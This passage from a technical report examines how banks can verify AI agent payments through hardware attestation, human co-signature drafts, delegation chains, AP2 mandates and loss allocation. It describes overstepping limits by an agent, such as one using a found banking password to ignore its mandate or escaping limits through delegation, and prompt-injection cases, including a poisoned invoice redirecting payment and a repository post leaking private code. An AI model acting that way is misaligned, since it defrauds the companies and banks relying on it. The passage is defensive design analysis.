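Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy that makes the comparison, so anyone who relies on the TPM component should confirm that their own policy makes it. Using an emulator did not affect this finding, because the omission was in the verifier's logic and a real chip would have produced the same result.

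The follow-up also bound the outcome differently, by extending its hash into a register that the verifier compares with a reference value. This works in a test with one known outcome, but a bank would need a new reference value for every wire transfer. The earlier method of signing the outcome's hash with the nonce therefore looks more practical for payments.

### Evidence at authorisation and evidence at payment

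A company may authorise its agent on Monday, and the agent may send the wire transfer on Wednesday. The Internet-Draft *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, August 2026) calls for separate platform evidence at authorisation and at payment.

On Monday the company issues an authorisation that names one key, one measured program, spending limits and an expiry time. The machine provides attestation evidence of its state, and the company registers the authorisation in a public log with a reference to that evidence. On Wednesday the bank requires new evidence, bound to a nonce the bank chose, before it releases the money.

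Monday's evidence can't rule out a model swap on Tuesday because it can't include the nonce that the bank generates on Wednesday. Wednesday's evidence can reveal the swap, but it isn't the evidence in the log, and it can't show an auditor which program the company had approved beforehand. Under the draft, the bank must not treat one piece of evidence as the other.

The draft lists nine checks before settlement. Four of them concern the platform:

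- The new attestation verifies and contains the bank's nonce.
- The key in the attestation is the key that the company authorised.
- The machine generated that key inside the protected environment, and the key could never have left it. A key that cannot leave now but could have left last month may already have copies elsewhere.
- The program's measured hash equals the one in the authorisation.

The remaining checks cover the signed instruction, the spending limits, expiry, the log receipt, the company's right to spend from the account, and any later statement that replaces the authorisation. The instruction also needs its own identifier, because the bank's nonce shows only that the attestation is fresh. Without that identifier, a thief could pair an old instruction with new evidence and have the bank pay twice.

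All nine checks can pass even if the approved program did not make the decision. If a signing service inside the protected environment accepts requests from any software on the machine, an unreviewed script could use it to sign the wire transfer. The key and measurements would be valid, but the script would have chosen the beneficiary. Hawkins bans such services, but the bank can't detect one from these checks. The draft's main proposed remedy is a log requirement that the company assert it has none.

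Like Msebenzi's draft, this draft distinguishes a failed check from one that could not be completed. If an outage looks like a refusal, people will push for payments to go through whenever a check can't be completed.

Hawkins withdrew this draft on 27 August 2026 in *Notice of Discontinuation* (2026), which pointed readers to working groups on SCITT, the IETF's architecture for transparency logs, and on x402, a system for agent payments. Hawkins runs a payment service whose key originates inside an Intel TDX environment, but the service predates the draft and does not implement it as written. The distinction between the two kinds of evidence is still useful, whichever group standardises it.

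### What the measurements leave out

Hawkins warns that attestation "proves provenance, not correctness". If the tested program has a bug that multiplies some invoices by 100, the hash will match every time because the bug is part of the program.

Even the approved version of a language model can make a bad decision on one invoice and a good one on the next. An auditor can't necessarily rerun the model to see whether it would decide the same way, because many systems choose the model's words partly at random. Sokolov notes that the signed quote still ties the outcome to the machine state but doesn't show that the model would produce that outcome again. A rerun would be meaningful only if the machine also measured the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

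Prompt injection exposes a more serious limit. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an instruction in a supplier's invoice to send payment to a new account. The invoice is data that arrives after the machine has measured its programs. The model's file, the filter and the surrounding software don't change, so their hashes stay the same and the verdict is still Attested.

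Ganesan describes a real 2025 attack in which a malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. Ganesan expects the authenticator to contain such an attack by limiting which repositories the agent may access. Measuring the agent's software would not have helped, since nobody had changed it.

The measurement may also not cover the model at all. Many agents consist of a fairly small program on the company's machine that sends each decision over the internet to a model at another firm. The company can attest to the program, but the model's provider could replace the model without changing any hash on the company's machine. To cover the model, the provider would have to attest to its own servers, including the graphics processors that run it. Sokolov also mentions cryptographic proofs that a particular model performed a computation,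 an approach that does not rely on the platform.

A model that runs locally can be included in the measurements, but someone has to set that up. An ordinary measured boot covers the startup software and may not measure the model's file. Sokolov acknowledges that not all deployments include the model.

### Physical attacks on the top level

AL3 depends on processors that keep their attestation keys secret. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current-generation DDR5 memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between its processor and memory to capture the traffic. The researchers recovered keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which both qualify for AL3 in Ganesan's scheme. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that some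 of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status.

Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign evidence containing any measurements. The bank's nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign it too. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements and that it still verified at Intel's highest trust status. Comparing the measurements with reference values would expose that forgery, but a forger could enter the correct hashes instead. The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for graphics processors, so an operator could run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it, which would be enough to hide the swapped model.

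The vendors do not regard this as a flaw they need to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, the same position Intel took on WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on older DDR4 systems. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to the forum post, a microcode update cannot repair the memory encryption, so processors already in service will stay vulnerable.

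How much this weakens AL3 depends on who can reach the machine. If the agent runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, the company probably can't attach anything to the server, so AL3 remains strong evidence against tampering by the company, though it now also depends on the provider's physical security and staff. If the server is in the company's own building, the company under suspicion has physical access to it. Forging the evidence would still take deliberate, skilled work, but $1,000 of equipment is little compared with a $2.4 million wire transfer.

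Ganesan's definition of AL3 doesn't cover the machine's location, so both servers would get the same level, and the bank has to ask about location separately. Before these attacks, Birkholz and colleagues warned that physical possession of a device makes various attacks possible. They suggest that a verifier can trust a list of specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer endorses. If the bank accepted evidence only from listed machines in a data centre it trusts, a key extracted from a second-hand server would no longer pass.

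## Human co-signature of a single action

A machine's measurements do not show whether a person approved an action. Many companies record approval as a click in a workflow tool, but whoever runs the tool can edit the database behind it. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes replacing the click with a co-signature made with a key that the approver holds. Schrock calls the scheme the EMILIA Protocol and uses a $2.4 million wire transfer as the worked example.

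The newest version of Schrock's draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) on the IETF's site is number 12, dated 16 August. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission, so no working group has adopted it.

### What the approver signs

An approval service prepares the request. The company may run this service itself or hire a vendor. (The draft calls whoever runs it the "operator", even if a different firm runs the agent.)

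The service first describes the wire in an action object, which lists the action type, treasury system, wire number, amount, currency, proposing agent, applicable policy and request time. The action hash is the SHA-256 hash of the object's canonical form. Amounts must be written as text because verifiers must reject any number with a fractional part.

The service can hide the beneficiary's account number by replacing it with a salted hash, which is the hash of the number combined with a random value. If the hash covered only the account number, a reader could hash possible account numbers until one matched. The bank must be able to recompute the hash, so it needs both the account number and the random value.

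The service puts the action hash inside a second object, the authorisation context, and the manager signs the hash of that context. A signature on the action hash alone would be equally valid at any bank, under any policy and on any date.

| Part of the context | In the wire example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | The hash of this wire | Using the approval for another payment |
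| Policy name and hash | Wires over $100,000, version 12 | Counting the approval under a different version of the rules |
| Audience | The payment service | Presenting the approval to a different institution |
| Approver and number required | The controller, first of two approvers | Passing off one approval as the full set |
| Session value | At least 128 random bits, the same for every approver | Combining signatures from separate approval sessions |
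| Nonce | At least 128 random bits, different for each approver | Using one signature twice |
| Issue and expiry times | 17:21:05 to 17:36:05 | Keeping the approval for later |

A context can also include a hash of the text prepared for the approver's screen and the agent's stated reason for asking. A later section covers both.

### Signing with a passkey

A passkey is a key pair that a phone, laptop or security key uses to log in without a password, under a web standard called WebAuthn. At an ordinary login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. The draft's only change is to replace the random challenge with the context hash. The device signs it as usual, but the signature is valid only for this wire transfer, under this policy, at this bank.

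The browser puts the challenge into a small record, and the device signs a hash of that record together with some data of its own, including several one-bit flags. The service has to send the bank both the record and the device's data so that the bank can reconstruct the signed bytes. Because the signature covers the flags, the service can't change them afterwards.

Two of the flags describe what somebody did at the device:

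- "User present" means that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it. Malware on a laptop can't touch a security key, but anyone who finds the key on a desk can.
- "User verified" means that the device also checked the person, by fingerprint, face or PIN. Someone who has stolen only the device should fail this check.

The draft requires the second flag, and the bank must reject a signature without it. But neither flag identifies the person. The device compares a finger with the fingerprints registered on it and reports only that the check succeeded. If the manager's assistant knows the PIN, the assistant's approvals look the same as the manager's.

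The flags are also only as reliable as the device that sets them. Software that imitates a security key can set both with nobody present. The company can rule this out by collecting the device's attestation when it enrols the key, which Schrock recommends but does not require.

In the draft's example, the service issues the context at 17:21:05 and the controller signs at 17:24:40. The controller could instead have refused by signing the same context hash with the decision "denied", which would have permanently ended the attempt. But the signature scheme doesn't stop the company from starting a new attempt for the same wire, so the bank could receive a valid approval without learning about an earlier refusal.

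Passkeys under this draft use ES256 or, where the device supports it, Ed25519. If ES256 has to be retired, a company can switch its own servers to another algorithm with a software update, but it may have to replace its approvers' devices.

### Checking the approval before the wire goes out

The service sends the bank a bundle with the action object, the contexts, the signatures and the proofs of the approvers' keys. Schrock sets out eleven steps for checking it. For the wire, they amount to the following:

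1. The bank recomputes the action hash and the context hashes, and confirms that every context refers to this action, with the same policy and audience.
2. It compares the session value with the one issued for this attempt.
3. It verifies each signature under a key that it trusts independently of the bundle, and checks the "user verified" flag.
4. It works out who was supposed to approve this wire and compares those people with the approvers in the bundle. Valid signatures from people whom the service picked are not enough.
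5. It checks its own clock against the expiry time, and its own name against the audience.
6. It fetches whatever current information its policy requires, such as whether the company has revoked the controller's key.
7. It applies its current policy again. If the rules changed at 17:30, an approval from 17:24 no longer counts.

The wire instruction may also arrive in a different format, such as the bank's usual payment message. The bank then needs a fixed rule for translating the instruction into an action object without losing any detail. Otherwise the bank could send a different payment from the one the controller approved.

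The check has three possible results. SATISFIED means the bundle passed. REFUSE means the bank found a definite mismatch, such as a different amount, an expired context or a missing approver. INDETERMINATE means the bank could not finish the check, perhaps because the list of revoked keys was offline.

Msebenzi's draft makes a similar distinction between failed and unfinished checks for stored records, but here a payment depends on the result. The bank must not treat missing information as a pass, so after INDETERMINATE it should hold the wire and retry the check until the context expires at 17:36. If the outage lasts longer, the approvers have to sign a new context. Repeating the check won't help after REFUSE.

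Schrock treats SATISFIED as one input to the bank's decision, and the bank may still stop the wire for its own reasons, such as a sanctions match.

#### Using an approval once

Suppose a fault makes the service send the bundle twice, a tenth of a second apart. If the bank's system checks that the approval is unused and then marks it as used in a separate step, both copies could pass the check before the system marks the approval. The draft therefore requires the system to check and mark the approval in a single indivisible (atomic) step. After that, no request can reopen the approval.

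The draft guarantees this only for systems that share the same record of used approvals. If the bank runs two payment systems with separate databases under one audience name, each could accept the approval once.

Timeouts are harder to handle. If the bank sends the wire into the payment network and gets no response, the bundle can't show whether the money moved, so a valid bundle doesn't make it safe to send the wire again.

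#### Who runs the check

Everything so far assumes that the bank checks the approval before it pays. Schrock also defines two weaker arrangements. In one, the company puts the check in software between the agent and its banking credentials. This guards against the agent's mistakes and prompt injection, but anyone who controls the company's code can bypass it. In the other, the agent acts without waiting for a check and the company keeps the signatures for auditors, so the co-signature can't stop an action.

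The same signature could appear under any of the three arrangements, so the draft requires the record to include a field identifying which one applied. The draft's reference software does not yet write that field.

After the bank has used the approval, the service assembles an action record with the signatures, the time of use and a log receipt. An auditor can check the record years later without a network connection. The check shows that the evidence is consistent and that the keys were enrolled at the time. If the company revoked the controller's key an hour after the wire transfer, the record would still verify, so the draft forbids software from describing such a record as "currently valid".

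### Who holds the approver's key

Schrock sorts approvers' keys into three classes:

- Class A keys are generated and held in a phone, laptop or security key, and the approver uses them through WebAuthn with a fingerprint or PIN. The draft recommends this class.
- Class B keys are held by software in the approver's own environment, such as a keychain or a phone app. They suit places where WebAuthn is impractical, such as a terminal without a screen.
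- Class C keys are held by the approval service, which signs for the approver after logging them in. The draft includes this class only to describe older systems.

A class C signature could be made while the controller is asleep. Under the draft, relying parties are to treat the signature as the service's claim that the controller approved the action, and the record must carry the label C.

Even class A depends on how the credential is enrolled. Many consumer passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so they are not bound to one device. An attestation collected at enrolment could help the bank distinguish synced passkeys from device-bound ones.

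According to the draft, the letters describe only who holds and uses the key, so readers should not treat them as grades. If the bank requires class A for every wire above $1 million, a signature could meet that requirement even if the company revoked the key last week, or if one person holds both of the keys that a two-person rule requires.

Schrock advises that other specifications require the properties they need, such as user verification, a device-bound key, different people, freshness and revocation status. NIST split its single assurance level for much the same reason.

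Custody also affects the risk of theft. A key is generally easier to extract from software than from a security chip, so theft is a larger worry for class B. A thief could use the controller's key to backdate approvals, just as with the company's own signing key. If the order of events matters and no independent evidence establishes it, Schrock requires the result INDETERMINATE.

### Requiring more than one approver

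The context in the example requires two approvals. This is an m-of-n rule, such as one under which any two of the company's three finance directors must approve. The service prepares a separate context for each director, and the action is authorised only if at least two are signed. The draft requires a test with the third context left unsigned, because a poorly written verifier might require all three signatures.

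Separation of duties requires the signers to be different people, and none of them may be the initiator, meaning whoever proposed the action. But the check compares identifiers, and the initiator on record is the agent. If the controller told the agent to prepare the wire and then approved it, the check would pass because the identifiers differ, even though one person was behind both steps. A company that wants to prevent this has to add its own rule.

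A companion draft, *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), tightens the rules. Approvers must have different keys as well as different names, in case somebody has enrolled one phone under two names. Each approver must also appear on a roster in a stated role, so a valid signature from a director in the wrong department doesn't count. The approvals must fall within a time window, 15 minutes by default, which gives an attacker less time to compromise the second approver after the first has signed. But this check relies on the times stated in the contexts, so it doesn't detect backdating.

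#### Signatures from two sessions

Suppose the treasurer and the controller must both approve a wire transfer. At 17:22 the treasurer signs and the controller refuses. Five minutes later the service requests approval again for the same action object. This time the controller signs, but the treasurer has changed their mind and does not. Neither session produced two approvals, yet the service now has an unexpired signature from each person for the same transfer.

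The session value stops the service from combining signatures from different sessions. The bank, or another party it trusts, issues a new random value for each session, and each approver's signature covers that value. If the treasurer signs in the first session and the controller signs in the second, their signatures cover different values, so the bank must refuse the pair. The service must not choose the value itself, because it could use the same one in both sessions.

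#### Proving the order of approvals

Some policies also prescribe the order of signatures. For example, an inspector might have to sign after the two directors. Earlier versions of the quorum draft included a hash of each approver's context in the next approver's context, which was meant to prove the order. Schrock found that this didn't work because the service could prepare all the contexts in advance, collect the signatures in reverse, and then present them in the expected order.

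Version 04, from September 2026, includes the previous approver's signature in the hash:

```
link = SHA-256(fixed label, zero byte, complete previous signoff)
```

The next approver signs a context that contains this link. Nobody can compute the link until the previous signature exists, so the inspector's signature must have come after that one. The link does not show what time either person signed, or that the inspector looked at the directors' approvals. Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new construction.

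A quorum makes fraud harder, because one stolen key or one bribed director is no longer enough. It does not stop two directors from colluding, an attacker from coercing both, or one person from enrolling two phones under two names and being counted twice. Splitting one key into shares is not a substitute for separate signatures, because reassembling the key shows only that someone combined enough shares, not that two people approved the wire transfer.

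### Who decides which keys count

To check the controller's signature, the bank must know which public key belongs to the controller. In Schrock's design, the bank looks this up in an approver directory, a signed list of each approver's identifier, public key, custody class, roles and period of validity.

Suppose a vendor runs the approval service and is the only party that signs the directory. An employee of the vendor could get the wire approved as follows:

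1. The employee creates a passkey on their own phone.
2. They add an entry that assigns the new public key to the company's controller, and sign the updated directory with the vendor's key.
3. When the agent proposes the wire, the service sends the request to the employee's phone.
4. The employee touches the fingerprint sensor. The phone sets both flags and signs the context.

The bank now has a valid class A signature under the key the directory lists for the controller. The employee could not forge a signature with the controller's real key, but did not need to. Schrock calls this "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it".

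The remedy is for the company to sign the directory with its own key, preferably one held in hardware. If the vendor operates the directory, each new entry also needs a signature from a company administrator or a group of already enrolled approvers, and the action record must include that signature. If only the vendor's key signed the directory, the verifier must treat every approval that depends on it as class C, even if the individual keys are class A.

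Schrock acknowledges that the reference software does not yet apply this downgrade. A bank that used the software unchanged could therefore accept the employee's signature at full value.

The remedy also protects the company better than it protects the bank. It guards against a dishonest vendor, but in a dispute over the wire the dishonest party may be the company, which now holds the directory key and could enrol a spare phone under its controller's name, just as the vendor's employee did. The bank would do better to keep its own list of approvers' keys, registered directly with the approvers, much as banks have kept specimen signatures. The draft permits this, since a verifier can use keys it has fixed in advance.

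Even a trustworthy directory links a key only to an identifier. Whether "jchen-controller" is the employee Jordan Chen depends on how the company checked identities when it enrolled the key. The draft leaves that check out of scope, but NIST's Identity Assurance Levels grade such checks.

### What has been tested

Schrock used several formal models, with software checking the protocol's rules against possible sequences of events. Within the modelled system, the software found no way to replay an approval, approve one's own action or execute an action with only partial approval. When the one-time-use rule was deliberately removed from one model, the software found a replay attack, which is some evidence that the model can detect the problem. But the models do not cover the approver directory or how WebAuthn ties a signature to the context hash, so they do not cover the attack by the vendor's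 employee.

Three reference verifiers in different programming languages agree on the published test cases, but they come from the same project. A separately written verifier passed 164 cases in July 2026. In August, after that test, Schrock added the bundle that the bank checks before payment. It has one verifier and 27 test cases, all from the same project as the reference verifiers.

### Two other ways to record approval

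*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes a similar scheme. The agent signs a request that names the action, the permitted approvers and their keys. The approvers then sign their decisions. If a policy requires several approvers, each uses their own key, and a single refusal ends the attempt. The organisation certifies each enrolled key with a key separate from the coordinating service's. Passkeys are optional.

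Two exceptions in counter-sign matter to a bank. If only one approval is required, the service may attest to the decision of a "vouched" approver, who signs nothing. Each request also has a default outcome that applies if nobody answers in time. The draft bans "approve" as the default where several people must approve, which implies that a request to one person may use it. The wire could then go out because the manager didn't answer in time. The service would still sign a record of the timeout, so the bank has to check who signed the record as well as whether the outcome is "approve".

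*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach based on OAuth, a widely used system in which an authorisation server issues access tokens for software to present to the services it uses. Under this approach, the bank answers the agent's request with a signed challenge that describes the wire. The authorisation server obtains any required approval and issues a short-lived token for that wire alone, which the agent presents to the bank.

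An advantage of this design is that the bank writes the description, and the agent cannot change it without invalidating the bank's signature. But the approver signs nothing and may be a policy engine instead of a person, so the token alone doesn't show that a human approved the wire.

| Design | Who holds the key | What is signed | Who can check it offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrock's authorisation receipt | The approver, except in class C | The hash of a context that includes the action hash | Anyone with the record and trusted keys for the approvers and the log |
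| Kumaresan's counter-sign | The approver, except for a vouched approver | The decision, tied to the agent's signed request | Anyone with the record, the public keys and the enrolment registry |
| The transaction challenge of Rosomakho and colleagues | The bank holds the key for the challenge; the approver needs none | The bank's description of the wire | The draft describes no offline check of the approval by outsiders |

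The designs can also work together. Schrock's context has an optional field that ties the approvers' signatures to a separate authorisation, such as an OAuth token. The bank would then have both the server's permission and evidence of who approved.

### What the added signature establishes

If the check returns SATISFIED and the directory is sound, the bank knows that a key enrolled for the controller signed this exact wire before the money moved. With a class A key on a genuine device, the bank also knows that somebody unlocked the key with a registered fingerprint, a registered face or the PIN. An auditor who sees only the stored record has weaker evidence of when the key signed and must rely on the log or the bank's records.

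Schrock states that the signature, or the record that contains it, does not establish several other things:

- that the person behind the identifier is the employee it names
- that the screen showed the payment that the signature covers
- that the approver understood the payment or legally consented to it
- that the payment was lawful or safe
- that the approver acted freely, or that two approvers did not collude
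- that the approver's key is still valid today
- that no unconnected system has accepted the same approval
- that the bank actually sent the money

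## Human approval given in advance

The company's payment agent may pay hundreds of supplier invoices a month, and the controller can't sign each one. Instead, the controller usually signs a mandate once, and the agent can then pay invoices within the mandate's limits without further approval.

### What a mandate contains

The Agent Authenticator, Ganesan's proposed program for holding an agent's keys, uses mandates of this kind. The design is mainly for coding agents, but its fields also suit payments. A mandate for November might look like this:

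| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent's key | Fingerprint of the payment agent's public key |
| Authenticator and its minimum level | The authenticator on the company's server, with the key in secure hardware (AL2) |
| Permitted services | The company's bank |
| Permitted actions | Paying invoices from 40 listed suppliers, up to $50,000 each and $400,000 in total |
| Actions that need fresh approval | Payments above $25,000 |
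| Delegation to other agents | Allowed |
| Expiry | 30 November |

The authenticator shows the controller the draft mandate in plain language, and the controller signs the mandate's hash with a passkey. The bank registers the mandate along with the agent's public key. Someone who steals a copy of the mandate can't use it without the matching private key.

When the agent wants to pay an invoice, the authenticator compares the payment with the mandate and signs a request if it fits. The bank then makes its own checks:

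1. The agent's key is registered, and nobody has revoked it.
2. The request names this bank and contains a fresh, unused challenge from it.
3. The signature verifies, and a counter in the request is higher than last time. If it isn't, somebody may have cloned the key, so the bank revokes it.
4. The request contains the hash of the registered mandate, which has not expired.
5. The mandate permits this payment.
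6. The protection of the agent's key meets both the mandate's minimum and the bank's own.
7. If the payment needs fresh approval, the request includes a valid one for exactly this payment.

The authenticator has already compared the payment with the mandate, but it runs on the company's machine. A bank that skipped step 5 would rely on the company's software to enforce the company's limits.

### Two flags for two kinds of approval

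An agent has no finger to put on a sensor, so Ganesan replaces the passkey flags "user present" and "user verified" with two others:

- "mb" means that the agent is acting within its mandate.
- "ha" means that a human approved this specific action.

For an $18,000 invoice from a listed supplier, the authenticator sets only mb. For a $40,000 invoice, it also sends a summary of the payment to the controller's phone. If the controller approves, the authenticator sets ha and attaches the controller's signature, which covers only that payment.

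The $2.4 million wire is outside the mandate, so the authenticator does not sign it. New approval doesn't override the mandate's limits. The controller would have to sign a wider mandate first or use a separate scheme such as Schrock's.

The bank can recompute mb by comparing the payment with the mandate, and confirm ha by verifying the attached signature. If it reads only the flags, it is trusting the authenticator to have set both correctly.

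### Passing authority to a second agent

The payment agent may hand some of its work to other agents. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an Internet-Draft, requires that each delegation pass on no more authority than the delegating agent has, and that an outsider be able to verify this. Otherwise a hijacked agent could get around its own limits by delegating to an agent with higher ones, and the controller's signature would appear to authorize payments the controller never allowed.

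Suppose the payment agent (A) delegates freight invoices to agent B, which delegates one customs broker's invoices to agent C:

| Limit | Controller's mandate to A | A's delegation to B | B's delegation to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $60,000 | $8,000 |
| Fresh approval needed above | $25,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Payees | 40 suppliers | 6 freight firms, including the broker | The broker |
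| Expiry | 30 November | 20 November | 12 November |

C can pay the broker $1,200 without another signature. A payment of $1,800 is within C's limit but needs fresh human approval. The bank should refuse a payment of $3,000 from C, even though the controller's mandate would let A make it.

If B tried to give C a limit of $12,000, the bank should reject the delegation, even if C is asking to pay only $500, because B's own limit is $10,000. B also can't raise the fresh-approval threshold above $5,000, because Reece lets a delegation tighten that requirement but never remove it. Ganesan adds that a delegation may not lower the minimum protection for keys.

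Limits on total spending are harder to enforce. Suppose B instead authorizes C and another agent to spend $40,000 each. Both amounts are below B's $60,000 limit, so each delegation looks valid by itself, but together they allow $80,000. The bank has to keep a running total for every mandate in the chain. If the agents can pay through two banks, neither bank sees the total.

All of this assumes the agents have no other way to pay. If C finds the controller's banking password on the server, it can log in and ignore the mandate. Reece points out that a valid delegation chain gives no information about actions taken this way.

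### Recording a chain without enforcing it

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that records delegations but leaves enforcement to other software. A token names the human and describes what they authorised. Each time one agent passes work to another, the token gains a numbered entry with the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of the action.

The signature on each entry covers the original authorisation and all earlier entries, so changing an entry invalidates its signature and all later ones. Somebody could still remove the newest entries unnoticed, because no later signature covers them.

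A recipient can check a token offline with the issuer's public key and the current session identifier. The recipient checks the version, expiry, original signature, numbering, entry signatures, chain length and session. None of these checks compares an action with what the human authorised. The token has no spending-limit field, so the controller's $50,000 limit would have to go into a free-text description.

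Dalugoda acknowledges that in version 0.1 all signatures use the issuer's key, and plans separate keys for version 0.2. An entry recording that B delegated to C is therefore the issuer's claim, which B hasn't signed. The token also lacks the controller's signature on the original authorisation. If the company is the issuer, it could invent the whole chain, including the human at the start. The protocol can detect when an outsider injects a false delegation, but it gives the bank little independent evidence in a dispute with the company.

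### Mandates for online shopping

Mandates are most developed in card and online payments. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The published specification is version 0.2, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, has taken over standardisation.

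AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides each approval into two parts. The merchant checks a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods. The merchant's payment processor and the firm that supplies the payment credential, such as a digital wallet, check a Payment Mandate. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the payment to the goods.

If the buyer is present, they see and approve the final basket on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. AP2 calls the result a closed mandate, but it is a co-signature, because the buyer approved one exact purchase.

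A buyer who will be absent approves "open" mandates that contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later assembles a basket, signs "closed" mandates with its own key, and presents both the open and closed mandates.

In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, from one merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199. The verifier confirms that the agent used the named key and that the merchant, currency and amount are within the limits. The check would fail if the price were $201, or if the mandates included a limit that the verifier's software doesn't recognise. In the second case, the verifier can ask for the buyer to come back and approve the final basket.

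Other limits can cover dates, frequency and total spending. The documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, so implementers need to agree on units before relying on a limit.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and uses mandates to limit the damage. Reuse is a weak point, because a hijacked agent might sign two purchases under one open mandate. AP2 requires the agent's own software to prevent this, while payment firms are allowed but not required to reject overlapping purchases.

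An AP2 mandate also doesn't always contain the buyer's signature. In the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the firm that supplies the agent obtains the buyer's consent on its own screen and then signs with its own key. The verifier has to trust that firm's account of what the buyer approved. The sneaker example uses this type of key.

Version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it could not express the chain from A to C.

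#### The card networks' schemes

The card networks have comparable schemes. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in one record. A Google executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* said it was compatible with AP2.

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, firms that let users pay through agents must register with Visa, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect that instruction and keep records.

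In October, American Express published Intent Intelligence, a framework that makes the buyer's approved instructions available to the card issuer before the agent buys anything. It had no live integrations at that point, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has drafted a framework for "Intent Services". These would let payment firms share information about recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, so they could track running totals that no single firm can see. The draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026 and is not yet a specification.

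Use remains limited. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that AI agents make few consumer card purchases, although payments executives expect growth. Stripe's Link wallet already uses tokens from Visa and Mastercard that include spending limits and information about what the buyer wants. AP2 has a list of supporting firms, but that is weaker evidence of use, and its public code samples only simulate payment providers.

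### Who bears the loss

AP2 provides evidence for disputes but doesn't decide who pays. Mondaq sets out how existing US law divides losses between customers, banks and merchants:

| Payment | If the agent exceeds its instructions | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit payment or bank transfer (Regulation E) | The law presumes authorisation if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments | The consumer |
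| Consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | The payment is arguably authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | The merchant in practice, if the dispute succeeds |
| Wire transfer or commercial payment order (UCC Article 4A) | The order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |

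In the $2.4 million case, the company would therefore probably bear the loss if the bank had followed the agreed procedure, even if nobody had authorised the wire. The company has good reason to include mandate checks in that procedure, because the bank would then be protected from the loss only if it performed them.

The law is less settled on whether customers can recover their losses from the firm that supplied the agent. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that card issuers generally carry the fraud risk when an agent authenticates properly, but that liability is unclear when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

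American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from some of these errors if a registered agent has sent the company the buyer's authenticated instructions. ABC Money reports that claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

Some banks have put the risk on customers who give agents their login details. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 similarly treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Under terms like these, proving that an agent broke its mandate may do little to help the customer in a dispute with the bank.

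A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). A US Treasury nominee declined to take a position on the issue in November, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

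### One careful decision or a hundred quick ones

The controller can spend an hour on one mandate, reviewing the supplier list and the limits. If a hundred approval requests arrive in a day, the controller may give each only a few seconds. A mandate may therefore receive more thought than all the approvals it replaces combined, though people can also sign a long list of permissions without reading it.

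Someone who signs a mandate in advance, however carefully, does not see the particular payment the agent later makes. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting all of the user's specifications, with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The booking would pass every check against the mandate, but the ticket is practically useless. Fraudulent payments can also fall within the mandate's limits. If someone changes a listed supplier's invoice from $2,400 to $24,000, the payment agent can pay it without fresh approval.

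This matters more when the mandate leaves more decisions to the agent. The sneaker mandate fixes the product, the merchant and the maximum price, so a verifier learns nearly as much from it as from approval of the purchase itself. The company's mandate leaves the agent to decide which invoices are genuine. The agent could spend the entire $400,000 in sixteen payments of $25,000 without asking the controller.
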